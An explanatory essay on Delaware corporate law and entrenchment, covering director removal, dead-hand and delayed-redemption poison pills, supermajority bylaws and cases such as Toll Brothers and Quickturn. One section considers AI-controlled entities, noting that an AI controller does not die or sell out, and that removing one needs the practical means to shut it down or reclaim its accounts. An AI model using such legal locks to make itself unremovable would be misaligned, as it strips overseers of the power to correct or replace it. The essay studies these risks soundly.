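# Entrenched control and the legal limits on making an AI unremovable

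## What makes a controller removable, and how can that be taken away?

A business corporation is a legal person that can own property, sign contracts and outlast everyone connected with it. Stockholders put up the money, a board of directors runs the business, and officers such as the chief executive do the daily work. The controller is whoever can in practice decide what the company does, whether through votes, an office, a contract or software. Company law normally lets somebody else remove the controller. Entrenchment means an arrangement that takes this ability away, or that stops others from changing the rules that protect the controller. Lawyers have fought over such arrangements for decades, and the same questions now arise for companies that build AI systems and, less familiarly, for legal entities that an AI system might run.

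### Who removes whom

Removability starts with the stockholders' vote. Under the *General Corporation Law* of the US state of Delaware, stockholders elect directors at an annual meeting, with one vote per share unless the charter, the company's founding document, provides otherwise. Directors whose terms have expired stay in office until their successors are elected, which would let a board stay indefinitely by never holding the meeting. The law prevents this by allowing any stockholder or director to ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to order a meeting once it is 30 days overdue. The voting shares represented at that meeting count as a quorum, however few they are.

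The Delaware Code lets the holders of a majority of the voting shares remove any director at any time, with or without cause. The main exception is a classified board, whose directors sit in two or three groups with terms ending in different years. Stockholders can remove these directors only for cause, unless the charter allows removal without it. If one class of stock has the right to elect a director, only that class can remove that director without cause.

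A charter cannot make someone a director for life, so anyone who wants permanence has to get it indirectly. *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* (Laster, 2024), a Court of Chancery opinion, cites a 2000 ruling that a charter may not name directors in advance, grant them permanent tenure or cut back the statutory right of removal.

Stockholders normally cannot fire officers directly, because the board hires and fires them. When John Gorman, the majority stockholder of Westech Financial, tried to remove its chief executive, the stockholders adopted a bylaw giving themselves the power to dismiss officers, and the court struck it down. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Gorman v. Salamone* (2015) explains that the bylaw would have let stockholders make business decisions that belong to the directors. Hodgson Russ' *Gorman v. Salamone* says the ordinary route is to elect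 friendly directors who then dismiss the officer, though a charter can reserve the power to stockholders. Removing a chief executive therefore usually takes two steps, and blocking either one protects the incumbent.

### Which rules outrank which

In *Sinchareonkul v. Fahnemann*, Laster (2015) ranked the rules that govern a company, with the statute at the top, then the charter, then the bylaws (the company's internal rules). A lower rule that conflicts with a higher one is void. The case concerned a distributor of surgical gloves, where two business partners each supplied half the directors. The bylaws gave the chairman, who always came from the same partner's side, a second vote to break ties. The other side objected that a bylaw could not grant extra votes, and Laster found the objection strong enough to deserve a prompt trial.

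A company can also restrict itself by contract. Since 2024, the Delaware Code has expressly allowed a company to promise a stockholder that it will not take specified actions without that stockholder's consent. Such a promise is unenforceable if it contradicts the charter or if the same term would be illegal in a charter.

| Source of rules | Who can change it | What it must not contradict |
|---|---|---|
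| Statute | The state legislature | Constitutional limits |
| Charter | The board proposes, then a majority of the outstanding stock approves | The statute |
| Bylaws | The stockholders, and also the board if the charter gives it that power | The statute and the charter |
| Contract with a stockholder | The company and that stockholder together | The statute and the charter |

A rule's legal rank is a poor guide to how hard it is to undo. Stockholders can repeal a bylaw without the directors' approval. A contract must give way to the charter, but stockholders cannot repeal it, and it still binds a newly elected board. The Delaware Code requires the board to adopt a resolution declaring a charter amendment advisable before stockholders vote on it, so a majority of stockholders facing an unwilling board must replace the board first.

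Corporate action that obeys all these layers must also be fair. Laster quotes the corporate scholar Adolf Berle, who wrote in 1931 that corporate action "must be twice tested", once by the technical rules and once by fairness. The fairness test rests on fiduciary duty, the duty of directors, officers and controlling stockholders to act loyally and carefully toward the company and its stockholders. Directors can fail this test by using a legal power mainly to keep their seats. The Delaware Code allows a charter to excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty.

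The duty constrains a controller less than it may seem to. The statute now shields many conflicted deals with a controlling stockholder if a committee of disinterested directors approves them or disinterested stockholders do so by a majority of the votes cast. A controller who loses a lawsuit over a disloyal deal normally pays money or gives up the deal but keeps its votes.

### Why Delaware

American courts generally judge a company's internal affairs by the law of the state where it incorporated, wherever it does business. A company therefore chooses its company law by choosing where to incorporate, and most large companies have chosen Delaware. The Delaware Division of Corporations' *Annual Report Statistics* puts the state's share at over two-thirds of the Fortune 500 and nearly 70% of US stock market listings in 2025. The state credits its flexible statutes, specialist court, experienced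 lawyers and fast filing office. The court matters most for the study of entrenchment because it has written most of modern American case law on companies, and few other places have tested entrenchment devices so often.

That lead is under some strain. Spotlight Delaware (2026) reported continuing worry in the state about companies leaving, but also official figures showing about 130,000 more entities at the end of 2025 than a year earlier. Some 72% of Delaware entities are limited liability companies, a looser form than the corporation, and a count of entities cannot show whether the companies with the most powerful controllers are staying. At least one such company, the rocket company SpaceX, is a Texas corporation, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*.

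### Removal, succession and amendment

A controller who wants to stay has three separate things to block.

A company's charter can give a controller power over his own removal. Under the SpaceX charter, only holders of a special class of stock with ten votes a share can remove Elon Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, and Musk holds most of that stock. According to Fortune (2026), the arrangement would give him 79% of the votes with 42% of the equity. The Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk told reporters that the removal clause was "not common", since boards usually keep the formal power to dismiss a chief executive.

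It also matters who chooses the successor, because removing a person achieves little if that person or an ally picks the replacement. At the investment bank Moelis & Company, the founder, Ken Moelis, had a contract that covered this. If a director he had chosen left the board, the board had to fill the seat with another person he chose.

The last is amendment of the protective rules, and blocking this alone can be enough to make a controller unremovable. Suppose a founder holds 11% of a company's votes and no office in it. The charter has an article under which no annual budget or senior appointment takes effect without the founder's signature, and changing that article takes 90% of the votes. The other stockholders can elect and replace all nine directors. But even if the new board unanimously proposes deleting the article and every other stockholder votes in favour, the proposal fails because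 they hold only 89% of the votes. They also can't first lower the threshold by simple majority, because the Delaware Code allows a charter term that requires a larger vote to be changed only by that larger vote.

Real charters contain such locks. In *Gunderson v. Trade Desk*, a 2024 opinion on the Delaware Courts website, the charter of the advertising company Trade Desk listed several articles as protected, including the protecting article itself. When the board proposed to turn the company into a Nevada corporation, a stockholder argued that this amounted to amending the charter and needed the larger vote. Delaware Litigation (2024) reports that the court disagreed because the clause covered only amendments made under the statute's amendment procedure, and conversion to another state's law is a different procedure. More careful drafting could have closed this gap, so the case is only limited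 evidence that such locks will fail by themselves.

A single document can cover removal, succession and amendment. *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc* (Laster, 2026) describes a contract that the founders of an insurance business signed with their company when it went public in 2018. The company needed the founders' approval to hire or dismiss its top officers and to amend its charter or bylaws, and the founders could nominate a majority of the board. These rights lasted as long as the founders and the other pre-listing owners kept 10% of the stock. They later sold enough shares to lose their voting majority but kept the contractual rights. In 2022 the company made the founders' thirty-year-old son its chief financial officer, and the stock fell more than 21% in a day. In June 2026 the court approved a settlement that narrowed the founders' rights but did not end them.

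### Two ways AI enters

The two AI cases differ in who the controller is. In an AI-controlled structure, an AI system in practice makes a legal entity's decisions. Delaware directors must be natural persons, so in a corporation the system would have to act through a human board that follows it, or through powers granted by the charter or a contract. In the other case, people control a company that makes AI. A legal device for this already exists in shares with unequal votes. Fortune (2026) names Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, both major AI developers, among the technology companies that have such shares.

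Removing an AI system also differs from removing a human chief executive. An executive who loses a vote leaves the building, and the bank stops honouring their signature. A resolution dismissing an AI system has no practical effect unless someone can shut it down, replace it or re-instruct it, and take back its passwords and accounts.

A Delaware corporation lasts forever unless its charter sets an end date, but its human controllers do not, and existing arrangements rely on this. Ken Moelis's special shares carry ten votes each only while he is alive, keeps a minimum stake and is not convicted of certain crimes. They also lose their extra votes if his employment ends because he is incapacitated or stops giving the business most of his working time. If the same terms applied to an AI system, the ones about death and incapacity may never take effect. It is also unclear whether the controller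 changes when the system's maker replaces one version with the next.

People also reduce their own control. Moelis held 96.8% of the votes after his company's listing in 2014 and 40.4% by early 2024, mostly because he sold stock. Founders sell because they want to spend the money, spread their risk or do something else. An AI system need not have any of these reasons. With a human controller, a badly drafted clause does harm for a few decades at most, unless control passes to an heir. An AI controller does not die of old age, so the only limits on its control are written ones, and the power to remove it matters more than it does with a human.

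### The case for entrenchment

Entrenchment can still be reasonable. Supporters of unequal voting say it lets founders pursue a longer-term vision and hold off activist investors, who buy a stake to press for changes. A board that has to defend itself to shareholders every year may cancel a project that would lose money for ten years before making a profit.

Permanence also makes promises believable. An AI company may tell its staff and the public that it will put safety ahead of profit, but they have little reason to rely on that commitment unless it is locked in so that next year's board can't drop it. Companies already accept limits of this kind from lenders, who often treat an unapproved dividend as a default. Laster calls that a legitimate protection. Buyers of newly listed stock can also read the terms before they invest. Nobody in the Moelis litigation disputed that investors in the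 listing had notice of the founder's contract.

Critics answer that the controller becomes less accountable while other people carry most of the financial risk. A group of investment officials made this complaint about SpaceX. Telling buyers about the arrangement in advance doesn't fully address it, because they can price in what a founder is like today, but hardly what the founder or a successor will be like in thirty years.

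In the takeover fights of the 1980s, boards under attack used the poison pill, a plan that makes a hostile purchase ruinously expensive unless the board cancels it. *Carmody v. Toll Brothers, Inc.* (1998) recounts that judges seldom ordered boards to cancel these plans, because prudent use often set off a bidding contest and got stockholders a better price. The same judges let boards delay a stockholder meeting to look for alternatives, but stopped them when they moved a meeting to deny apparent winners their victory or added seats to keep a majority whatever the vote. This is a good argument for letting a controller resist for a while, but a much weaker one for permanent control, because stockholders could still vote out the boards that won those better prices.

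## Can a board stop its elected successors from undoing its decisions?

In the 1980s, a board with a poison pill could hold off a buyer, but its stockholders could still elect new directors to cancel the pill. Some boards then rewrote their pills so that newly elected directors could not cancel them. Delaware's courts ruled against two such boards in 1998, while federal judges applying Georgia and Pennsylvania law sided with boards in similar cases. At least one prominent scholar of company law thinks the Delaware Supreme Court got it wrong.

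### How a poison pill works

Suppose a company has 100 shares, and a hostile bidder (one the board opposes) has bought 15 of them. The pill gives every stockholder except the bidder a right to new shares. If each of the other 85 shares gains one new share, the total rises to 185 and the bidder's holding falls from 15% to 15/185, or about 8%. If the new shares are free, the bidder also loses nearly half the value of its stake to the other stockholders.

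Real plans can be much harsher. *Carmody v. Toll Brothers, Inc.* describes one that the home builder Toll Brothers adopted in June 1997. Each share carried a right. Once anyone acquired 15% of the stock, every other holder could pay $100 per right and receive stock worth $200. The shares were trading at about $18, so $200 would have bought about eleven of them. If every other holder had done this, a 15% stake would have shrunk to about 1.4%. If the bidder then merged with Toll Brothers, the same rights would let those holders buy the bidder's stock at half price, which would dilute the bidder's other owners too.

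A bidder who understands this stops short of 15% and negotiates. The board can cancel the rights for a nominal payment, so in practice it decides which buyers can proceed. Over 2,000 companies had pills by May 1998, according to Regan's *Dead End* (1999), a law review note on the Toll Brothers case. Many of them faced no bidder at the time. Neither did Toll Brothers, whose two founders owned about 37.5% of the stock, but home builders were buying one another and the board thought the company might be a target.

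### Voting the pill away

The Delaware Supreme Court approved the basic pill in 1985, in *Moran v. Household International*, partly because stockholders could still elect a new board. A bidder could stay just under the trigger and run a proxy contest, asking other stockholders for proxies, which would authorise it to vote their shares. If it won, the new directors could cancel the pill. In *Pills, Polls, and Professors Redux*, Martin Lipton recalled inventing the pill in the summer of 1982 and called this way of removing it a fundamental part of the pill.

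Bidders could expect little help from the courts, so they followed the suggestion in *Moran* that they could try to replace the board by election. They began to announce a slate of board candidates together with their offer for the shares. A classified board slowed them down, because winning a majority took two annual elections, but it did not stop them.

Boards and their lawyers came up with three terms to stop a newly elected board from cancelling a poison pill. A dead-hand provision lets only the directors who adopted the pill, or successors they approve, cancel it. A no-hand provision lets nobody cancel the pill once stockholders have elected a new majority. A delayed-redemption provision, or slow hand, has the same effect for a fixed period, such as six months.

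Toll Brothers had a "dead hand" poison pill, which only "continuing directors" could cancel until June 2007. These were the directors in office when the board adopted the pill, plus any later director whom a majority of the continuing directors had recommended or approved. Nobody connected with the bidder could qualify. The group could therefore choose its own successors for the full ten years without ever winning a contested election.

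If stockholders with 60% of the shares want to accept a bidder's price, they can elect the bidder's candidates, who will take their seats, appoint executives and set budgets. But the sale won't go through, because only the incumbents can cancel the pill, and they oppose the sale. A stockholder who favors the sale but wants a board with all its normal powers therefore has to vote for the incumbents.

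### The New York case

A New York trial court was the first to rule on such a term, in 1988. Bank of New York was trying to take over Irving Bank, and Irving's board amended its pill during the fight. According to Regan, the amended pill allowed cancellation if continuing directors still formed a majority. Otherwise, the new directors had to be the immediate successors of continuing directors and had to have either won two-thirds of the vote or taken their seats when no merger proposal was pending. In *Poison Pills*, Lipton (1988) gave clients a simpler version, that a new board elected by less than two-thirds of the shares could not cancel the pill.

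This was milder than Toll Brothers' version, since a big enough victory would have let the challengers cancel the pill. The court struck it down anyway. New York law allowed restrictions on a board's power only if they were in the charter and all the founding incorporators or all the stockholders had consented, and Irving's charter had no such restriction. Regan thinks the judge cared more that incumbents re-elected with 51% of the votes kept the power to cancel, while challengers elected with the same 51% did not get it. The judge wrote that the evil of the provision was that it was "selective in the deprivation".

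For a decade almost no court returned to the subject. According to Regan, this is because takeover fights tend to end before a judge has to decide. Either the two sides settle and cancel the pill as part of the deal, or the bidder gives up.

### The Toll Brothers ruling

James Carmody, a Toll Brothers stockholder, sued over the provision in Delaware's Court of Chancery, and the company moved to dismiss his case. On such a motion, the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal wrong. Vice Chancellor Jacobs found that Carmody had legally sound claims under both the company statute and the directors' fiduciary duties, but he held no trial and never finally declared the provision invalid.

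The company first argued that the case was premature because no bidder had appeared and the directors had not refused anyone. Jacobs disagreed, reasoning that a dead-hand provision deters bids and election challenges from the day a board adopts it, so stockholders can sue without waiting for a takeover fight. This matters for entrenchment generally. If courts wait for a confrontation before reviewing an arrangement that works by discouraging challengers, they may never review it.

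Carmody's first statutory claim was that the plan unlawfully gave some directors a power that others lacked. Delaware law allows this only if the charter provides for it, and only stockholders may elect the more powerful directors. The complaint alleged that Toll Brothers' charter had no such term and that the continuing directors were choosing their own successors. The company answered that boards often delegate tasks to committees without any charter clause, and that the continuing directors were in effect a committee for cancelling the pill. Jacobs rejected the comparison because a board or its successor can abolish a committee at any time, whereas no later board could have abolished Toll Brothers' two ranks of directors before 2007.

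The statute also puts the board in charge of the company's business unless the charter provides otherwise. Under the pill's dead-hand provision, a new board that wanted to sell the company would need permission from the continuing directors, who would probably be a minority by then. If stockholders had replaced the whole board, there might be nobody left to give it.

Carmody's other two claims concerned loyalty. Under the 1988 case *Blasius v. Atlas*, a Delaware board that deliberately interferes with the stockholders' vote must show a "compelling justification." Toll Brothers replied that its plan did not stop anyone from nominating candidates or voting. Jacobs disagreed because a vote that cannot change the disputed decision is no use to the people casting it. He also relied on *Moran*, in which the Supreme Court had allowed pills on the understanding that stockholders could vote out a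 board that refused to cancel one. A dead hand removes that reason for allowing the pill.

The company also argued that, because its board was classified, the provision could do no harm unless a bidder made a fair offer, held it open for more than a year, won two proxy contests and committed itself to a third. Jacobs replied that few bidders would keep a financed offer open that long while markets moved. If so, the provision would usually prevent a contest from starting.

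The last claim was that the defence was out of proportion. Under the *Unocal* test, a board resisting a takeover must show that it reasonably saw a threat and that its response was reasonable in relation to it. A response fails if it coerces stockholders or if it makes a successful proxy contest impossible or "realistically unattainable". Jacobs held that the complaint described both.

Because the case was at an early stage, some of these conclusions are weaker than others. The statutory claims depended on the wording of the plan and the charter, which a trial could hardly have changed. Whether the plan was proportionate depended on facts, and at trial the directors could have tried to prove a serious threat. Jacobs did not consider whether a dead hand provision would be illegal even in a charter, because Carmody's lawyers raised that argument too late. He also expressly did not rule on a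 provision that lasted only a limited time, such as six months.

### Quickturn and the six-month limit

A time-limited version appeared four weeks later. Mentor Graphics, a maker of electronic design tools, wanted to buy Quickturn, whose technology let engineers test chip designs before the chips were made. Quickturn had won patent rulings that shut Mentor out of the American market, and owning Quickturn would have solved that problem. On August 12, 1998, Mentor offered $12.125 a share, about 50% above Quickturn's latest share price but about 20% below its price in February. Mentor also announced that it would try to replace Quickturn's board.

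Quickturn's directors were unusually sympathetic defendants. According to the Delaware Supreme Court's opinion in *Quickturn Design Systems, Inc. v. Shapiro* (Holland, 1998), seven of the eight were independent outsiders. They met three times in nine days, and four of the five valuation methods their bankers used gave values above Mentor's offer. They had some reason to think that Mentor was trying to buy the company during a temporary slump.

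Quickturn's directors then amended the bylaws so that a meeting called by stockholders would take place 90 to 100 days after the company had checked the request. They also replaced the dead-hand term in the company's existing pill with a delayed-redemption provision. If stockholders elected a new majority, then for 180 days the new board could not cancel the pill to help a deal with anyone who had nominated or financed its members. Together, these changes would have delayed Mentor by about nine months.

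After a five-day trial, the Court of Chancery upheld the bylaw and struck down the delay on cancelling the pill. It accepted that the board had seen a real threat: stockholders might sell too cheaply because they did not know what the company was worth. The directors said the delay would give any new board time to learn the company's value before selling it, but the court found six months out of proportion to that aim. Under that reasoning, another board could have defended a shorter delay or offered a better reason for one.

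The Supreme Court removed most of that room. It affirmed the result because the provision conflicted with the board's statutory power to manage the company. Holland acknowledged that the delay limited the new directors in only one respect, but it limited their power to negotiate a sale of the company, which is of fundamental importance to stockholders. The court held that the statute gives "any newly elected board" its full power from the start.

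The court needed this broader reasoning because the unequal-directors argument from Toll Brothers did not apply to Quickturn's provision, which restricted every member of the new board equally. The court also relied on fiduciary duty, which directors owe at all times. Suppose that two months after the election the new directors concluded that Mentor's deal was the best one available and that loyalty to the stockholders required them to accept it. The provision would have forbidden them to do so for another four months. A defence that would make a new board breach its duty is invalid, even if the breach would be brief.

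One practical reason to agree is that a takeover offer may not survive for nine months, so a limit that looks temporary can last as long as the decision it affects. The bylaw survived partly because Mentor did not appeal that point, and the lower court warned that a delay of that length would not always be reasonable. But the two measures differ in kind, because the bylaw postponed the election while the pill's new term reduced what the election could achieve.

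Delay had some value to stockholders too. FindLaw's *Corporate and Securities Update*, a law firm survey written before the appeal was decided, noted that Quickturn had meanwhile announced a transaction with Cadence Design Systems. Under the Supreme Court's ruling, incumbent directors can hold out for a better deal while they are in office, but they can't force the next board to do the same.

The statute allows limits on a board's authority if the charter contains them, and the court pointed out that Quickturn's charter had none. A dead-hand provision in a charter would therefore avoid the main objection in *Quickturn*, but neither Delaware court said that it would be valid. In favor of validity, a board cannot amend a charter without a stockholder vote, so investors would have either voted on the term or bought their shares with it in place. But the conflict with fiduciary duty would remain,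 and a founder who writes the charter before selling any stock has no outside stockholders to persuade. A board may also be able to bind its successors by contract. According to *Delaware Amendments* (2024), the law professor Brian Quinn has suggested that a 2024 statute may have revived the dead-hand pill.

### Georgia and Pennsylvania

A year before *Toll Brothers*, a federal judge in Atlanta upheld a dead hand pill that could be cancelled only with the consent of at least one continuing director. The company was Healthdyne, a Georgia maker of products for breathing and sleep disorders. Its shares had traded at $8.88 before Invacare, which made wheelchairs and medical equipment, tried to buy it. Invacare offered $12.50 a share in January 1997 and had raised its offer to $15 by June, but Healthdyne's board refused every time.

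The order, which Invacare's *Amendment No. 24 to Schedule 14D-1* (1997) reproduces in full, rests mainly on the Georgia statute. That law gives directors "sole discretion" over the terms of a poison pill and says they need not appear in the charter. New York law had supported the opposite conclusion, so Judge Clarence Cooper saw no reason to follow the Irving case. He also observed that Georgia's takeover statutes give continuing directors a special role. One statute requires their approval or recommendation for certain mergers with a large stockholder, which made it hard to argue that such a role violated the state's public policy.

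Invacare had also proposed a bylaw that would order the sitting board to remove the dead hand before the election. Cooper held that this too was invalid, because stockholders could not use a bylaw to override the directors' discretion. He added that in a publicly traded Georgia company, a bylaw limiting the board's powers needs the approval of every stockholder. Healthdyne's stockholders could therefore win the election and still be unable to cancel the pill or rewrite the rule. They would have to win over a continuing director or prove in court that the board had been disloyal.

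The difference in statutes explains much, but not all, of the split between Georgia and Delaware. Cooper also held that the dead hand provision did not interfere with voting, because stockholders could still elect whomever they liked. Jacobs rejected the same argument a year later as plainly wrong. Jacobs has the better argument, because Cooper's reasoning would let a board strip its successors of the power to sell the company, borrow, and replace the chief executive, all without interfering with the right to vote.

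In the larger Pennsylvania case, the industrial group AlliedSignal made a $9.8 billion hostile bid in August 1998 for AMP, the world's largest maker of electronic connectors. AlliedSignal planned to ask stockholders for written consent to expand AMP's board from 11 seats to 28 and fill the 17 new ones with its own officers and directors. AMP changed its poison pill so that no director, old or new, could cancel it once a new majority had taken over. AlliedSignal said in its complaint that such a pill appeared to be unique in American corporate history, and argued in its appeal brief that the bar on cancelling it violated Pennsylvania law.

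Judge James Giles let AMP use the pill, the Los Angeles Times' *AlliedSignal Loses Round in Fight for AMP* reported. He found that the term was within the board's powers and that the directors had not breached their duties, according to a FindLaw article from a law firm involved in the case. Lipton (1998), in *The AMP Decision*, told clients the next day that the holding on the pill was peculiar to Pennsylvania law. He was more interested in the part of the ruling about AlliedSignal's candidates, who already owed loyalty to AlliedSignal, which wanted to pay as little as possible for AMP. Giles blocked the campaign until the candidates stated that as AMP directors they would serve AMP alone. AlliedSignal's appeal failed, the Los Angeles Times' *AlliedSignal Appeal in AMP Bid Fails* reported, and AMP arranged to merge with Tyco International instead.

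This conflict of interest is the best reason to distrust a board installed by a bidder. A bidder's employees might cancel the pill and sell the company to their employer at too low a price. But that does not mean the old board should be able to disable the new one. In *Quickturn*, Mentor conceded that its nominees would owe their duty to Quickturn and all its stockholders, and a stockholder could sue them if they breached it. AMP's term would also have stopped a new majority of independent directors from cancelling the pill.

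Neither ruling carries as much weight as *Quickturn*, because both came from federal trial judges interpreting state law, and the state's own courts can disagree. Cooper's decision on the dead hand was also preliminary. He held, without a trial, that Invacare was unlikely to win. Still, the two cases show that only some states ban dead-hand provisions, so a board or founder who wants one has a reason to incorporate outside Delaware.

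### Boards bind their successors all the time

Every long contract limits what a future board can do, and the law professor Stephen Bainbridge criticizes the Delaware Supreme Court on that basis in *Dead Hand and No Hand Pills*. Companies promise lenders not to pledge their assets to anyone else, agree to bond terms that take effect if control of the company changes, and promise merger partners not to look for other buyers. Bainbridge calls these promises precommitments and considers a poison pill another example. He argues that a board may get a higher price by committing itself in advance, much as a car buyer does better after leaving most of the money at home. He finds no "firebreak" between the term in *Quickturn* and other precommitments, so he thinks a reading of the statute that forbids that term threatens them all.

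Bainbridge also thinks the court damaged the principle it meant to protect. Delaware law gives the board sweeping authority over the company, including the power to make binding commitments, and the court took power from the current board to protect future ones. He would have dropped the flat ban and asked in each case whether the directors had acted loyally and reasonably.

An ordinary contract gets the company something in return, such as a cheaper loan, but this common reply isn't enough because a pill can also bring a benefit. Healthdyne's board had a pill, and Invacare's offer for the company rose by a fifth in about five months. Another reply is that a new board can usually break a contract and pay damages, whereas a dead hand pill leaves it with no legal power to act at all. That difference is real, though courts sometimes enforce contracts directly, and damages can be too high to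 pay.

The better reply depends on what triggers the restriction. A ten-year lease binds the directors who signed it as well as their replacements, so they have a reason to be careful about the rent. A dead hand provision doesn't restrict the directors who adopt it while they stay in office. It takes effect only when stockholders elect someone else, which is what the New York judge objected to in 1988. Quickturn's provision fails this test too, even though it treated all new directors alike, because only the election of a new majority could trigger it.

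So there is a line between safe and unsafe commitments, but Bainbridge's list has items on both sides of it. A promise not to pledge assets is safe. A bond term that takes effect on a change of control may not be, depending on how the contract defines the change. Loan terms that let the lender demand repayment when stockholders replace the board look much like a dead hand provision, although *Dead Hand Proxy Puts and Shareholder Value* (Griffith and Reisel, 2017) found that stockholders did not react badly to them. *Carmody v. Toll Brothers, Inc.* discusses a similar Delaware case from 1991, in which a company had barred cuts to its pension plans for five years after any new investor reached 35% of the stock without the old directors' approval. The judge's main objection was that the "enemy" included anyone the stockholders elected whom the board had not nominated.

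*Quickturn* does not draw this line, which is a problem for the court's defenders. Read literally, its language covers any contract term that limits how directors carry out their duties, including terms in many ordinary agreements. Bainbridge is right that the opinion's reasoning is too broad. He is less persuasive about the outcome, since the trial court applied the kind of review he recommends and also struck the provision down.

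Bainbridge's case-by-case review would make a difference for milder terms. FindLaw describes several that lawyers were considering at the time, including a pill that nobody could cancel for a short period after an election, and one that a new board could cancel during that period only for an offer above a minimum price. A careful board might be able to defend either of these at trial. But stockholders would have to vote before the trial ended, without knowing what their candidates would be able to do, and a bidder might decide not to start the contest. A flat ban is probably better for restrictions that an election triggers, even though it rules out a few reasonable ones, but case-by-case review makes more sense for ordinary long contracts.

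## When do bylaws and voting rules unlawfully block removal?

The Toll Brothers and Quickturn boards left stockholders free to elect new directors but tried to limit what those directors could do. Other boards have interfered with removal itself, by requiring a good reason or an unusually large majority to dismiss a director, or by adding seats while a challenger was still collecting votes. Delaware judges can settle most disputes over removal rules by reading the statute closely. Cases where a board followed the statute but acted at a suspicious moment are harder, because judges have to assess the board's motives.

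### The right and its two exceptions

The majority's right to remove directors with or without cause comes from section 141(k) of the Delaware Code. Strine (2000), in *Rohe v. Reliance Training Network, Inc*, traces the section to 1974 amendments. Before then, the statute mentioned removal but didn't specify who could do it, though judges had long accepted that stockholders could dismiss a director for cause. Cause means something like converting company funds, grossly neglecting the job or being incompetent.

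The for-cause exception makes staggered boards (also called classified boards) useful. Without it, a majority could ignore the three-year terms and dismiss every director at once. Large companies have been giving up these boards under pressure from institutional investors. The share of S&P 500 companies with one fell from 32.1% in 2011 to 10.9% in 2015 (Reder and Onyeador, 2017, *Doubling Down on “Plain Language”*). Directors on a staggered board also have no vested right to finish their terms. In *Roven v. Cotter* (1988), the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed stockholders to end a staggered board by charter amendment and then remove directors without cause. But stockholders can't do this if their directors refuse to propose the amendment.

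The other exception protects cumulative voting, a method of election that lets a minority win a seat. With nine seats to fill, each share carries nine votes, and its holder can put all nine on one candidate. Someone with 11 of a company's 100 shares can therefore give one candidate 99 votes. The holders of the other 89 shares have 801 votes, which is only 89 for each of nine candidates, so they can't fill every seat. Under the ordinary removal rule, though, they could dismiss the minority's director the next day. To prevent this, the statute provides that when stockholders try to remove only part of the board without cause, a director stays in office if the votes against removal would have been enough to win the seat under cumulative voting. The majority can still remove the whole board at once, but the minority can then elect someone again.

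### Seven names in a charter

The principle that a charter cannot make someone a director for life comes from the 2000 ruling in *Rohe*. Christine Rohe and Constance Rohe Saxman had helped found a Pittsburgh company that broadcast educational seminars, and they controlled nearly 75% of its stock. In late 1998 Gilat Communications paid $4 million for about 30% of the equity and the right to appoint three of seven directors. The new charter stated that the board members "shall be" seven named people, including both women, and gave no end date.

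The third founder, Darrell Meador, later joined Gilat's directors in accusing the two women of charging personal expenses to company credit cards and giving relatives improper raises. In May 2000 Meador and Gilat voted them off the board for cause. The women replied that the charter guaranteed their seats until January 2002, when the company was due to buy back Gilat's shares.

The women's argument had some merit, because the company was a Texas corporation when it adopted the charter, and Texas let stockholders fix by unanimous agreement who the directors would be and for how long. But the company had moved to Delaware in 1999 with the women's consent. Strine held that a Delaware charter can name directors only for an initial period, and that every director on a board without staggered terms must face election each year. The women's reading would have made the clause invalid, so he read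 it as a list of the first directors and upheld their removal.

Gilat's votes determined the result, so Strine also had to decide whether Gilat could vote to remove directors it had not appointed. The class-only rule is limited to removals without cause, so every voting stockholder can vote on a removal for cause. Strine suggested that nobody should have to tolerate a director whose misconduct justifies dismissal.

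Under the ruling, stockholders can still bind themselves by contract in ways that a charter cannot bind them. Gilat could have promised to vote for the two women for three years, but the documents contained no clear promise of that kind, and Strine refused to infer one that would take an election away from the majority. He also doubted that even a clear promise would oblige a stockholder to keep voting for a director who had stolen $250,000 from the company. New York courts treat honesty as an implied condition of such agreements, but Strine didn't need to decide whether Delaware courts should do the same.

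### Cause without a staggered board

VAALCO Energy, a Houston oil and gas producer, gave up its staggered board in 2010 but kept a charter clause, repeated in its bylaws, that allowed directors to be removed only for cause. In the year to September 2015, its stock lost nearly 80% of its value. Investors with about 11% of the shares started collecting written consents to replace four of the seven directors, and the company answered that they had no cause for removal.

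*Delaware Court Invalidates Commonly-Used Corporate Classified Board Provision* (Reder and Meyers, 2016) recounts that Laster ruled against the company from the bench that December. Section 141(k) allows for-cause-only removal when a company has a staggered board, and VAALCO no longer had one. The company's best argument was that the statute lets a board have "1, 2 or 3 classes", so a board whose members all stand for election together is a staggered board with one class. Laster called this "somewhat oxymoronic" and noted that VAALCO's stockholders had voted to end the staggered board, not to approve a one-class version of it. When the company warned that about 175 other public companies also had for-cause-only removal without a staggered board, he called such terms "wacky provisions" and blamed people who had not read the statute.

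VAALCO's clause was in its charter, and stockholders had approved it when the board was still staggered. Their approval did not make the clause valid, because a charter cannot override this part of the statute.

The rule is strange policy. The law permits a staggered board with for-cause removal, which can keep an unwanted director in place for almost three years, but forbids VAALCO's version, which could have done so for no more than about one. Laster accepted that in theory the milder combination might not harm Delaware's policy, but he thought the words of the statute left him no choice. But the rule allows quick decisions. The investors had their ruling about three months after they began, without a trial over anybody's motives. They settled within two days for much less than they had sought. Two directors resigned, the investors chose one replacement, and both sides agreed on the other.

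### The two-thirds bylaw

Nutrisystem, a diet company, had a bylaw that required both cause and the votes of two-thirds of all outstanding stock to remove a director. Its board dropped the cause requirement, apparently in response to the VAALCO ruling, but kept the two-thirds vote. A stockholder sued, and in *Frechter v. Zier* (2017) Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock struck down the bylaw.

The directors argued that because the statute says a majority "may" remove a director, it merely permits removal by a majority, and a bylaw can require a larger vote. They pointed to seven other sections that use "shall" or "must" to fix a required vote. Reder and Onyeador report that Glasscock found this reading unnatural. "May" gives a majority the choice of whether to remove a director, and that right would be worthless if a majority could use it only when the bylaws allowed it.

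Delaware law allows some supermajority bylaws. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Frechter v. Zier* (2017) treats the court's opinion as guidance on which voting rules must be in the charter and which can be in the bylaws alone. Section 216 of the statute lets bylaws set the vote for company business only where the statute doesn't specify a vote for that action. For example, the statute leaves the vote for electing directors open but specifies a majority for removing them. National Law Review's *Chancery Court Invalidates Supermajority Director Removal Bylaw* notes that section 141(k), which covers removal, lacks the "unless otherwise provided" wording that makes some other sections defaults.

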